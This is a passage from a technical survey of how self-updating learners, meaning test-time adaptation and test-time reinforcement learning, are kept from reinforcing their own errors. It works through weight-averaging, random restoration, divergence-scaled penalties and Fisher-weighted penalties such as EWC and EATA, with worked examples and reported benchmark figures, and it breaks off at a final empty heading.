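# Anchors, resets and fresh ground truth: how self-updating learners are kept stable, and what it costs them

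## How a learner trained on its own outputs reinforces its errors

Engineers usually train a machine-learning model once, on examples that people have labelled, and then freeze its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) before putting it to use. This works as long as new inputs resemble the training examples. When the inputs drift, the model makes more mistakes, and correct labels for the new inputs are often late, expensive or missing. One response is a self-updating learner, which keeps changing its parameters on new inputs, using training signals that it wholly or partly generates, such as its own predicted labels. Since nobody has to supply the answers, it can keep training wherever it can run. But a mistake in one round's output can become a training target in the next, and the mistake then grows. A stabilizer is any device that engineers add to prevent this growth. Stabilizers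 tend to slow useful learning as well.

### Three self-updating learners

Suppose an outdoor camera feeds an image classifier trained only on photographs of clear weather, and fog comes in and later turns to rain. Test-time adaptation means updating the trained model on these unlabelled images as they arrive. The source model is the classifier before any updates. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark for this situation, in which one artificial image corruption fades out while another fades in, over runs of 7.5 million images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) lists other sources of drift, such as a change of camera, road scenes from a different city and imaging devices in a different hospital.

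Language models can train on their own answers in a similar way. In test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model samples 64 responses to each question and a program extracts the final answers. The most common answer is treated as correct, though nobody checks it. Responses that end in that answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The model then trains on 32 of the responses, which makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. With only this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school competition, but slipped from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

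A developer can also update a learner a whole generation at a time, by training a new model on text that its predecessor wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate use of such text causes irreversible defects in the new model. Rare material disappears first. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that, in simple word-frequency models, the time until a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

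### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimization

A pseudo-label is a label that the model predicts and then trains on as if it were correct. For each unlabelled input x, the learner picks a label ŷ, usually its own most probable class, and changes its parameters to reduce w(x) · d(ŷ, p(y|x)). Here p(y|x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels, d measures how far those probabilities are from the pseudo-label, and w(x) is the weight given to the example. As Liang and colleagues point out, pseudo-labels are inevitably inaccurate when the inputs have shifted, because the model that produces them learned on different data. Designers clean up the labels, give doubtful ones a low weight, or choose a d that is less sensitive to wrong labels. These remedies help, but the cleaning and weighting typically rely on the model's own predictions and features, so they can miss an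 error that the model makes confidently and consistently.

Entropy minimization needs no explicit label. The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p log p, is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Lowering the entropy therefore makes the model more confident in its prediction, whatever that prediction is. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) used entropy as the only training signal because they had found that lower-entropy predictions on corrupted images were more often right.

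For each batch of images, Tent discards the averages and spreads that the model's normalization layers stored during the original training and estimates new ones from that batch. After the model makes its predictions, Tent computes how their entropy would change with each layer's scale and shift settings, and adjusts those settings to lower the entropy. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch. Tent adjusts only these settings, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues found that updating all the parameters never improved on the source model.

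A single wrong prediction shows how training to reduce entropy can reinforce an error. A classifier sees a van in fog and gives "bus" a probability of 0.60 and "van" 0.40. Let p be the probability of "bus" and z its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An update with step size η moves z to z + η · z · p(1 − p), so z grows with every update because it starts positive. With η set at 4 to keep the arithmetic short, four updates on the same view raise p from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.81, 0.91 and 0.96. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.18, which meets the training objective, but the classifier is now almost certain that the van is a bus. Pseudo-labels would also push the prediction towards "bus", differing mainly in the size of the push, which is greatest when the model is least sure, whereas the push from entropy shrinks to zero at an even split.

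In practice, Tent adjusts settings shared by all the images in a batch, so clearer vans in the same batch might correct the prediction for this one. Wang and colleagues rely on this sharing to prevent the trivial outcome in which each prediction just becomes more confident. Whether it works depends on how many of the predictions were right to begin with. On small photographs from ten classes, with severe artificial corruption, the source model's error was 40.8%. New normalization averages alone reduced it to 17.3%, and adding entropy minimization reduced it to 14.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from image statistics, which don't depend on the predicted classes, while the signal from the model's own predictions added 3 points.

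Two digit-recognition tests show the dependence on the starting point more clearly. A model trained on photographs of house numbers had an error of 18.2% on handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent cut this to 10.0%. A model trained on handwritten digits started with an error of 71.3% on house numbers, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues report this failure but don't explain it. As in the van example, Tent probably made the model more confident in predictions that were mostly wrong.

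### A two-answer example

A small example shows the same dynamics. A learner faces a question with two possible answers and gives the right one with probability a. Training rewards it for matching its own majority answer. If a is above 0.5, the majority is right, and each update raises the log-odds of the right answer by a step s. If a is below 0.5, the majority is wrong, and each update lowers the log-odds by s. With s = 1, a learner that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. One that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.20, then 0.08, then 0.03. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 94 in three updates, though neither has received any information about the answer.

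The fixed step has a basis in theory. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) start from the usual objective in reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards good responses and subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model. Fully optimizing this objective with the majority answer held fixed would multiply that answer's odds by e^(1/β), raising its log-odds by exactly 1/β. A real update covers only part of that distance, so 1/β is an upper bound on s. The steps add up because the derivation takes the current model as the new reference in every round. Assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update increases its share, the paper proves that its probability converges to 1.

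For simplicity, the example assumes that the more likely answer always wins the vote. In fact, with a = 0.6, the wrong answer would win about one vote in twenty with 64 samples and about three in ten with 8 samples (ties broken at random), so a learner with a near 0.5 can start off in either direction by luck. Real questions also have many possible answers, so a right answer can win the vote with far less than half of the samples.

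More seriously, the example omits errors that spread between questions. All questions share the same parameters, so an update on one affects the others. He and colleagues trained a small model on six mathematics problems, one at a time, where its highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong. Even so, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The result is encouraging but narrow, because when the model trained directly on those two problems, its highest-rewarded responses were already mostly right. It is just as possible for training on one problem to make right answers to others wrong, and the example captures neither effect.

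The example does capture how a single question behaves when a model trains on its own answers. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems separately, with an entropy-based reward, the model's top answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of them. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether or not it was correct. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through majority-vote training and saw the lower branch of the example. Among the questions that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none by the last third of training. Questions that had gone bad rarely recovered. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-4B, which ended worse on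 0.8% of questions in one standard set, against 53.8% for the Llama model. Even so, the Llama model's average score on that set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. An average can hide losses on individual questions, and a count of the questions that got worse doesn't measure how large those losses were.

The loop does not correct itself because it is closed. As Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the model generates the candidates, votes on them and trains on its own vote, so a popular wrong answer gains vote share in every round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that the majority-vote reward can contain no more information about which responses are correct than the responses themselves do.

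Zuo and colleagues found that their trained models surpassed the majority-vote accuracy of the initial model, which one would expect to be the ceiling. This is consistent with the inequality, because training on one question can bring out ability that the model already had on another, so later votes come from a better model. What the model and its inputs together contain still limits accuracy, but it's hard to know in advance where that limit lies.

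### Two kinds of stabilizer

Some stabilizers limit how far the self-generated signal can move the learner. They include a penalty for leaving the source weights, a reset to an earlier saved state, and a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is a saved copy of a language model. These limits add no information about what is true. Suppose one stops the log-odds in the two-answer example from moving more than 1 from their starting value. The learner that started at 0.4 then stops at 0.20 instead of sinking toward zero, and the learner that started at 0.6 stops at 0.80 instead of rising toward certainty. The limit doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it restricts improvement as well as error. Returning to the source weights restores what the learner gained from the original labelled training, which can help a great deal after a long drift, but it adds no information about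 how the world has changed since that training.

Other stabilizers bring in outside information: human-written text, a program that checks answers, labels bought from experts, or a test on labelled cases. In the example, only such information can reliably correct the mistaken learner. If someone supplies the correct answer for one update when a is 0.40, the same step of 1 raises a to 0.64. The majority is now right, and the learner's own votes raise a to 0.83 and then 0.93 over the next two updates, with no more outside labels. Later correction takes more labels. After one update in the wrong direction, it takes two correct labels to get a back above 0.5, and after three it takes four. This is the best argument for limiting movement, even though doing so adds no knowledge, because a learner that has drifted less needs fewer correct labels to recover.

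Outside information varies in how strongly it can correct a learner's errors. Liao and colleagues use a program to rerun the calculations in each response and give extra voting weight to the responses that pass. This changes the outcome only if the passing responses have enough combined weight to overturn the majority. A test on labelled cases held out of training can block a bad update but doesn't supply the right answer. Any outside source can also be wrong or out of date.

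### Collapse and the cost of preventing it

Press and colleagues define collapse as a fall in accuracy below that of the unadapted source model. On their long image streams, this eventually happened to all but one of the leading methods they tested. Their definition is the better one for deciding whether to let a model adapt at all, because leaving it unadapted is always an option. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses the word for a common end state in which the model assigns every input to one of a few classes. Entropy minimization favors that state because a classifier that answers "bus" with certainty to every image has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. The two definitions often apply to the same models, but a classifier can be less accurate than its source model while still spreading its answers over many classes.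 In work on successive generations of models, collapse means the gradual loss of the variety present in the original human data.

Adaptivity cost is the accuracy, or the speed of response to real change, that a learner loses because of a stabilizer. One way to measure it is to run the learner through a brief stretch of new conditions with and without the stabilizer and compare its accuracy. Press and colleagues did this with one adaptation method on the shorter of two image streams. Its accuracy was 41.8% with a penalty on moving the weights and 43.8% without it, a loss of 2 points.

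Time to recover is measured separately, as the number of inputs or updates the learner needs after a change before its accuracy returns to a chosen level. The change may come from the world or from the stabilizer. Lim and colleagues observed that accuracy drops abruptly after a full reset to the source weights and takes considerable time to return to its earlier level. In the two-answer example, suppose the correct answer switches once the learner has reached 0.97 on the old one. With correct labels and a step of 1, the new answer rises above 0.5 after four updates, or after seven if a stabilizer halves the step. Without labels, the learner doesn't recover with or without the stabilizer, because its own votes still favour the old answer.

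The long-run margin over the unadapted model is the learner's accuracy over a long stream minus that of a frozen copy of the source model on the same inputs. It shows whether adaptation was worthwhile. A stabilizer that appears to reduce accuracy a lot on a short shift can appear to reduce it little by this measure. On a medium-difficulty version of the longer stream, where the frozen model scored 17.3%, the method that Press and colleagues ran with and without the penalty finished 18.1 points above the frozen model with it and 16.2 points below without it. Each of these measures needs some correct labels, if only for scoring. The learner's own signal can't replace them because, as He and colleagues found, the majority-vote reward can keep rising while accuracy falls.

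## Pulling the weights back toward the original model

One way to limit a learner's drift is to keep a copy of the source model's weights and, after each update, move the current weights part of the way back to them. The correction is larger the further the weights have drifted. The main decision is how strong to make the pull.

### Penalty, averaging and random restoration

Let θ be the learner's current weights, θ₀ the source weights and L the loss computed from the learner's own signal. A uniform squared penalty changes the training objective to L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖². The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the current and source weights, multiplied by the same strength λ for every weight. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, it adds −2ηλ(θ − θ₀) to each update, which removes a fraction 2ηλ of the distance to the source.

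Averaging the current weights with the original ones has a similar effect without changing the objective. ROID, which Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) introduced in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, makes an ordinary update and then replaces θ with αθ + (1 − α)θ₀. With α at 0.99, their standard setting, each averaging step removes 1% of the distance between θ and θ₀. ROID trains only the normalization layers' parameters, so the stored copy of their original values takes up little memory.

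CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) describe in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, instead resets a random sample of the weights to their source values. After each update, it draws a mask M with one entry per weight, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It then replaces the weights W with M ⊙ W₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ W, where W₀ is the source weights and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The experiments used p = 0.01, so each step reset about 1% of the weights and the rest kept their adapted values.

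The strength of all three methods can be measured by r, the average fraction of the distance to the source that one update removes. It equals 2ηλ for the penalty, 1 − α for averaging and p for restoration. By this measure, ROID and CoTTA pull equally strongly toward the source at their published settings. The penalty formula fails under optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. Averaging and restoration act after the optimizer's step, so their r is exactly what the developer sets.

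*Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-time Adaptation* (Lee and Chang, 2024) presents CMF, which also combines current and source weights but lets the source weights move too. This allows lasting change but has a drawback, explained below.

### CoTTA's teacher and its restoration step

CoTTA has another slow-moving set of weights, which is easy to confuse with the pull toward the original model. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that trains and a teacher that supplies the pseudo-labels and the final predictions. After each student update, the teacher's weights become αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, where θ′ is the teacher's current weights and θ is the student's, so the teacher is a running average of past students. A single bad batch barely changes the teacher, which makes its targets steadier and usually more accurate than the student's own predictions. When the source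 model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of that image.

None of this limits how far the student and teacher can drift from the source weights. The teacher starts at those weights but follows the student. With α at 0.999, the source's direct share of the teacher falls to about 5% after 3,000 updates. If the student drifts steadily in a wrong direction, the teacher drifts the same way after a delay. Only the restoration step pulls the weights back toward W₀.

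Wang, Fink and colleagues measured what each part added. They took a network trained on clean photographs from ten classes and ran it through 15 kinds of image corruption in turn, at the highest severity, with 10,000 images of each. They scored each prediction as the network made it and never told the network that the corruption had changed. Tent, the entropy-minimizing method, had an average error of 20.7%, no better than the 20.4% from new normalization statistics alone. Using the teacher's targets lowered the error to 18.3%. Averaging over altered copies then lowered it to 17.4%, and adding restoration lowered it to 16.2%.

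The 1.2 points from restoration came late in the stream. Restoration made almost no difference on the first three corruptions, and the error was 0.3 and 0.6 points higher with it on the second and third. On the twelfth, a loss of contrast, it cut the error from 13.6% to 10.6%. One would expect this pattern if restoration limits accumulated drift, though it may also make the model adapt slightly less well at the start. Restoration was the last component added, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do without the teacher. The result is also from 2022 and covers only one short stream, and CoTTA did much worse on later, longer ones.

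### Setting the strength

In random restoration, the reset rate p determines the average age of the weights, meaning the number of updates since each was last reset. If p is 0.001, a weight is reset on average once in 1,000 updates, so the mean age settles at about 1,000. The chance of a weight going 3,000 updates without a reset is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At CoTTA's published rate of 0.01, the mean age is 100 updates, and about 5% of the weights go 300 updates without a reset. A developer can compare these figures with how long conditions last. If fog usually persists for 5,000 updates, resetting weights every 100 updates on average would discard most of what the learner could have learned about fog.

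How far the learner can drift depends on the size of its updates as well as the rate of the pull. In the two-answer example, suppose that each update moves the log-odds by s, always in the same direction, and the pull then removes a fraction r of the total shift. The shift stops growing when the two balance, at about s/r. With s = 0.01, a pull of r = 0.001 limits the shift to about 10, and r = 0.01 limits it to about 1. The stronger pull gives the limit that stopped the mistaken learner at 0.20. The shift covers only about two-thirds of the distance to its limit in the first 1/r updates, so a trial run much shorter than that is a poor test of whether the pull is strong enough.

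Real weights don't translate into log-odds this neatly, but the ratio is still a useful guide. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles s, so r has to double too to keep the same limit. Marsden and colleagues tied the two together in this way when they added averaging to Tent, at a ratio of five to one.

They also tried a range of strengths on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs from 1,000 classes, again at the highest severity and with one corruption type after another. The table gives the error of two networks, an older convolutional design (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-b-16). They ran ROID without two of its other components to make the effect of the pull easier to see.

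| Pull per update, r | ResNet-50 error (%) | ViT-b-16 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 60.1 | 47.9 |
| 0.001 | 58.4 | 47.4 |
| 0.0025 | 57.0 | 46.7 |
| 0.005 | 56.3 | 46.7 |
| 0.01 | 56.1 | 47.0 |
| 0.05 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
| 0.1 | 63.0 | 55.3 |
| Source model, no updates | 82.0 | 60.2 |

Any value of r from 0.0025 to 0.01 works about equally well, so the setting doesn't need fine tuning. Outside that range, too strong a pull does more harm than too weak a pull. For ResNet-50, a pull ten times stronger than the best one is 6.9 points worse, while one ten times weaker is 2.3 points worse. But too weak a pull could do far more harm on a longer stream or with a cruder loss. At r = 0.00025 the pull needs thousands of updates to take full effect, and ROID's loss already helps guard against collapse by giving less weight to uncertain predictions and to those that resemble its recent output.

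How much the pull helps depends on the order in which images arrive. Averaged over several datasets and networks, it reduced ROID's error from 46.1% to 45.0% when one kind of shift followed another. When the images were also sorted by class, the error fell from 60.4% to 46.7%. When all the kinds of shift were shuffled together, the error rose slightly, from 46.4% to 46.9%. Marsden and colleagues explain that the learner tends to overfit to a narrow run of images but not to a broad mixture. On two datasets that contain a single lasting shift, one of artistic renderings and one of sketches, their loss weighting did best with no pull.

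### PeTTA: a pull that grows with divergence

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, argue that no fixed value of r can work both in stable periods and at the start of a collapse. They start from a model of collapse simple enough to solve.

In this model each input is a single number x, drawn from one of two bell curves, with mean μ₀ for class 0 and μ₁ for class 1. The classifier keeps an estimate of each mean and starts with the correct values. It assigns each input to the curve that fits it better, then moves that curve's estimated mean a little toward the newly assigned inputs. Let ε be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. The inputs labelled 0 have an average of (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁, so each mistake moves the estimate for class 0 toward μ₁.

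Let d be the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1. Hoang and colleagues prove that d shrinks whenever

ε > 1 − d/|μ₀ − μ₁|.

At the start d equals |μ₀ − μ₁|, so the right-hand side is zero and any error moves the estimate. The threshold rises as the estimate drifts. With true means of 0 and 2, an estimate that has moved to 0.4 keeps drifting only while more than 20% of the inputs labelled 0 are wrong. A constant error rate therefore shifts the estimate by a fixed amount, and a full collapse requires an error rate that keeps rising. The collapse is complete when ε reaches the overall share of class 1. By then the classifier labels everything 0, and a single curve covers all the data.

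The same thing happened in a simulation with 6,000 inputs in batches of 10. When a tenth of the correct class-1 labels were deliberately flipped at each step, the two curves merged into one. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate. The theory describes what has to be true during a collapse but can't predict when one will begin, because it takes the error rate as given instead of deriving it from the classifier's state. It does suggest that similar classes should merge first, since |μ₀ − μ₁| is small for them. That matches what happened to RoTTA, an earlier teacher-and-student method, which ended up labelling almost every animal a deer and most vehicles an airplane.

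Nobody can compute ε in use, because it depends on the true labels. PeTTA, the method that Hoang and colleagues built on this analysis, tracks divergence from the source model instead. For each class y it stores the average of the network's internal features on source data, μ₀ʸ, and their variances, Σ₀ʸ. It also keeps a running average μ̂ʸ of the features of incoming images that it assigns to that class. The divergence is

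γʸ = 1 − exp(−(μ̂ʸ − μ₀ʸ)ᵀ(Σ₀ʸ)⁻¹(μ̂ʸ − μ₀ʸ)),

which is 0 when the two averages coincide and approaches 1 as they separate. PeTTA averages γʸ over the classes predicted in the current batch. It then multiplies the penalty strength by this average γ and the teacher's update rate by 1 − γ. A learner close to its source adapts almost freely. One that has moved a long way feels nearly the full penalty, and its teacher almost stops moving. PeTTA also penalizes departures from the source model's predictions, a device more familiar from language models.

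To test whether accuracy lasts, Hoang and colleagues ran each method through the same series of conditions 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. On the ten-class photographs, the source model's error was 43.5%. RoTTA's error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the twentieth, while PeTTA's fell from 24.3% to 23.0%. On ImageNet-C, where the source model's error was 82.0%, RoTTA's rose from 68.3% to 99.6% and PeTTA's fell from 65.3% to 60.2%. PeTTA also remained stable on the continuously changing benchmark of Press and colleagues, averaging 64% error over 80,000 updates, against 83% for the source model. Its first-pass errors were close to RoTTA's or lower, so by that comparison it lost little early accuracy by being more stable. A more aggressive method, TRIBE, did better than PeTTA on the ten-class photographs, averaging 17.5% error, but collapsed on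 ImageNet-C.

Tests with parts of PeTTA removed show that a fixed weight penalty achieved little in this setting. Averaged over the 20 passes, the error on the ten-class photographs was 42.6% without any penalty and 42.0% with a fixed one. Letting the penalty grow with divergence cut the error to 27.1%, and slowing the teacher as well cut it to 23.9%. On ImageNet-C, the growing penalty alone left the error at 92.7%, worse than not adapting. Slowing the teacher as well reduced it to 75.7%, and adding the penalty on predictions brought it to 60.5%. The penalty on predictions by itself gave an error of 68.1%, so the adaptive pull on the weights accounts for only part of the improvement.

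The same tests also provide evidence that a constant pull can keep a model stable. ROID, which uses fixed 1% averaging, stayed between 62.3% and 62.7% on ImageNet-C through all 20 passes, within about 2 points of PeTTA's average. It updates only normalization settings and uses a weighted loss, both of which probably helped. A constant pull seems to be enough when the drift it has to balance is small, as the s/r calculation would predict.

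PeTTA is fairly easy to tune. Changing its base penalty strength from 1 to 100 moved the average error by no more than 2 points on the three datasets tried. The choice of distance mattered more. On ImageNet-C, the error was 70.8% with a penalty on the squared distance between the current and original weights, and 60.5% with a penalty on the angle between them. PeTTA also needs feature statistics from the source data and a small store of recent images balanced by predicted class. Some deployments can provide neither.

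Newer work still uses the source model but relies less on distance between weights. *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) studies models that label every region of an image with categories from a written list. It adds two stabilizing terms to an existing method's loss, one of which requires an extra pass through the source model. An optional filter recovers some of the lost time by skipping some inputs, but slightly lowers peak accuracy. CMF is still used as a baseline. *Tempora* (2026), which evaluates adaptation methods under time pressure, describes CMF's updates as weighted by diversity and certainty, much like ROID's. A good score for CMF therefore can't be attributed to its moving source alone.

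### When the pull fails

The pull toward the original weights can be too weak to prevent drift. CoTTA updates every weight in the network, so it has far more to hold in place than ROID does. Marsden and colleagues alternated corrupted and clean images, with 50,000 of each kind, and found that CoTTA's error on the clean images rose after every corruption despite its restoration step, while ROID's stayed close to the source model's. A restoration rate that has worked on one network also may not work on another. In Marsden and colleagues' main comparison on ImageNet-C, CoTTA reduced ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 63.1% but raised the vision transformer's from 60.2% to 77.0%.

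Keeping the weights stable also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the ten-class photographs in the recurring test, ROID's error stayed at about 73% over 20 passes, compared with 43.5% for the source model. The likely cause is that the normalization statistics are computed from each batch and become inaccurate when a batch contains only a few classes, which weight averaging can't fix.

The opposite failure is a pull that blocks a permanent change the learner needs to make. Suppose the source model gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer that was once right and no longer is, and each correct label moves the log-odds by 0.01. The log-odds have to move by 2.2 before the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. That takes 220 updates with no pull and about 248 with r = 0.001. With r = 0.01 it never happens, because the shift levels off at 1, which leaves the old answer with a probability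 of 0.77 however many correct labels arrive.

Letting the source move, as CMF does, removes this barrier. In a simple version, the anchor covers a fraction m of its distance to the learner at each update. With r = 0.01 and m = 0.001, the new answer takes over after about 1,500 updates. But the anchor follows errors just as readily. Under a steady wrong drift of 0.01 per update, learner and anchor would move together by about 0.9 every 1,000 updates, with no limit. A moving source slows the drift, leaving time in which someone might notice an error, but it no longer guarantees that the learner stays near a model known to work.

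PeTTA has the same problem. Its divergence measure doesn't distinguish a necessary change from an accumulating error, so a class whose appearance has changed for good could trigger a stronger penalty and slow the teacher's updates. The published tests would be unlikely to reveal this, because they favour staying near the source. In them, the correct label for a given image never changes, and every condition in the recurring streams eventually comes back.

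Random restoration has its own risk because it produces an untested mixture of old and new weights. A tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v. In the source model both are 1. Training moves them to u = 2 and v = 0.5, which leaves the output unchanged because their product is still 1. Restoring only v doubles the output, and restoring only u halves it. Averaging the two models gives a product of 1.5 × 0.75, or about 1.13, which is much closer to the original. Marsden and colleagues note that averaging works when both models lie in the same basin, roughly a region of weights where the loss stays low along the straight path between them. They add that this usually holds for models trained from the same starting point. Restoring random weights moves the model off that path, so being in the same basin offers less protection.

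CoTTA limits the danger by restoring few weights at a time and by predicting with the teacher, which averages over many mixtures. Its ablation suggests that the mixtures helped more than they hurt on small photographs, though they weren't tested separately from the teacher. A developer can check for trouble by restoring the student with several different random masks and immediately scoring each result on a few labelled cases.

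All the uniform versions also treat every weight alike, whether the source model depends on it heavily or hardly uses it. In *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Tian and Lyu (2024) similarly criticize teacher-and-student methods for updating every parameter indiscriminately, which can erase knowledge that different conditions share. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, so it can help choose which weights to restore and which to leave free.

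## Protecting important weights with Fisher information

With Fisher information, a designer can hold the sensitive weights tightly and leave the others free to adapt.

### Measuring a weight's importance

The Fisher information of a weight θᵢ is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)²],

where E means the average over many inputs x and over labels y drawn from the model's own probabilities p(y|x). The derivative measures how quickly the log-probability of a label changes as the weight moves, and squaring it stops increases and decreases from cancelling. If the weight moves by a small amount δ, the predictions shift by about ½Fᵢδ² on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

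Suppose a two-class classifier has a single weight w and gives an input x log-odds of wx. If p is the probability it assigns to one of the classes, that input adds p(1 − p)x² to the average that gives the Fisher information of w. With x = 1, the contribution is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Inputs with uncertain predictions therefore count for much more than inputs with confident ones.

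The complete Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which would mean 625 trillion entries for a network with 25 million weights. Practical methods keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, and estimate it by averaging squared gradients over some examples. The diagonal ignores how weights act together. In a tiny network whose output is its input times u times v, with both weights at 1, raising both by 0.1 shifts the predictions about twice as much as the diagonal implies. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 barely shifts them, though the diagonal gives the same estimate for both changes.

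### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used these estimates on a problem with real labels. When a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, it tends to lose its ability at A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), computes the importances once the network has learned A, and then minimizes

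L_B(θ) + (k/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θ₀ᵢ is the weight's value at the end of training on A, and k sets how much A counts relative to B.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Given independent data for the two tasks, the most probable weights are those that maximize log p(B's data | θ) + log p(θ | A's data). The first term is −L_B. The second contains all the information about the weights from A's data, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. EWC approximates p(θ | A's data) with a bell curve centred on θ₀, narrow for weights with a large F and wide for the rest. The logarithm of that curve gives the penalty, so training on B no longer requires A's data.

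To see what the penalty does to one weight, suppose that the new loss is a bowl with curvature h, rising by h/2 times the squared distance from the weight's new optimum. The penalty rises by (k/2)F times the squared distance from the old value. The two slopes balance when the weight has travelled a fraction

h/(h + kF)

of the way to the new optimum. With h = 1, a weight with kF = 0.25 goes 80% of the way and a weight with kF = 4 goes 20%.

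In a network with both of these weights, where k = 1 and each new optimum is one unit away, the Fisher penalty removes 66% of the new task's loss. A uniform penalty that did the same damage to the old task would let both weights move only 27% of the way to their new optima and would remove 47% of the loss. The Fisher penalty does better because it allows damage to the old task where that most reduces the new task's loss.

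Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar contrast in practice when they trained a network on a sequence of tasks, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty preserved the first task much better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on shuffled and rotated digits in a replication with the same title as the original paper, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The network again forgot much less with EWC than with plain training, but it learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

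These tests supplied correct labels for every task. In a self-updating learner, L_B is an entropy or pseudo-label loss, which provides no independent evidence about the right answers, so minimizing the sum of the two terms no longer gives the most probable weights. The penalty can still limit damage to the source model's abilities, but Bayes' rule no longer determines how strong it should be.

### EATA's penalty and filter

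Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, brought the penalty into test-time adaptation with a method called EATA. They assumed that the original training data were unavailable, so EATA estimates importance from unlabelled images. It first uses a detector to screen out unfamiliar inputs and collect a small set of images that resemble the source data. The source model then assigns each image a pseudo-label. EATA computes the gradient of the loss on each pseudo-label, squares it, and averages the results over the set to get F. It computes F once, before adaptation starts, and keeps the same values even when conditions change.

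Using only the predicted label makes the estimate smaller than the true Fisher information. In the two-class example, an input with p = 0.9 now contributes (1 − p)² = 0.01 instead of the 0.09 from averaging over both labels. An input with p = 0.6 contributes 0.16 instead of 0.24. A larger k can compensate for the overall shrinkage, but the contributions from confident predictions still shrink more than the others, which further reduces the importance of weights that serve mainly those predictions.

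During adaptation, EATA minimizes S(x)·H(x) + (k/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)², where H is the entropy of the prediction and S is a weight that can be zero. Like Tent, it changes only the scale and shift settings of the normalization layers. Storing the importances Fᵢ and source values θ₀ᵢ for these settings took 9.8 MB on a standard network, compared with 5,675 MB for running Tent. Niu and colleagues chose k/2 so that the two terms had similar magnitudes. This meant 2,000 on ImageNet and 1 on the small ten-class photographs, so a value chosen for one model is a poor guide to the value another needs.

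The weight S(x) filters images with two tests. The first drops any image whose prediction entropy is above 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, this threshold is about 2.76, and the weight of the remaining images rises from 1 at the threshold to about 16 at zero entropy. The second test compares an image's predicted probabilities with a running average of earlier predictions used for training, and drops the image if they are too similar, on the grounds that the model would learn little new from it.

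On images with severe random noise, Tent's error was 71.6%. The entropy test lowered it to 65.7% and the similarity test to 65.0%, and together they cut the number of images used for updates from 50,000 to 19,121. But the filter can't detect confident mistakes. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), Tan, Chen and colleagues later tested EATA on a vision transformer and found that the adapted model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the unadapted model. An entropy threshold screens out fewer errors as confidence becomes a poorer guide to correctness.

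### What the penalty adds

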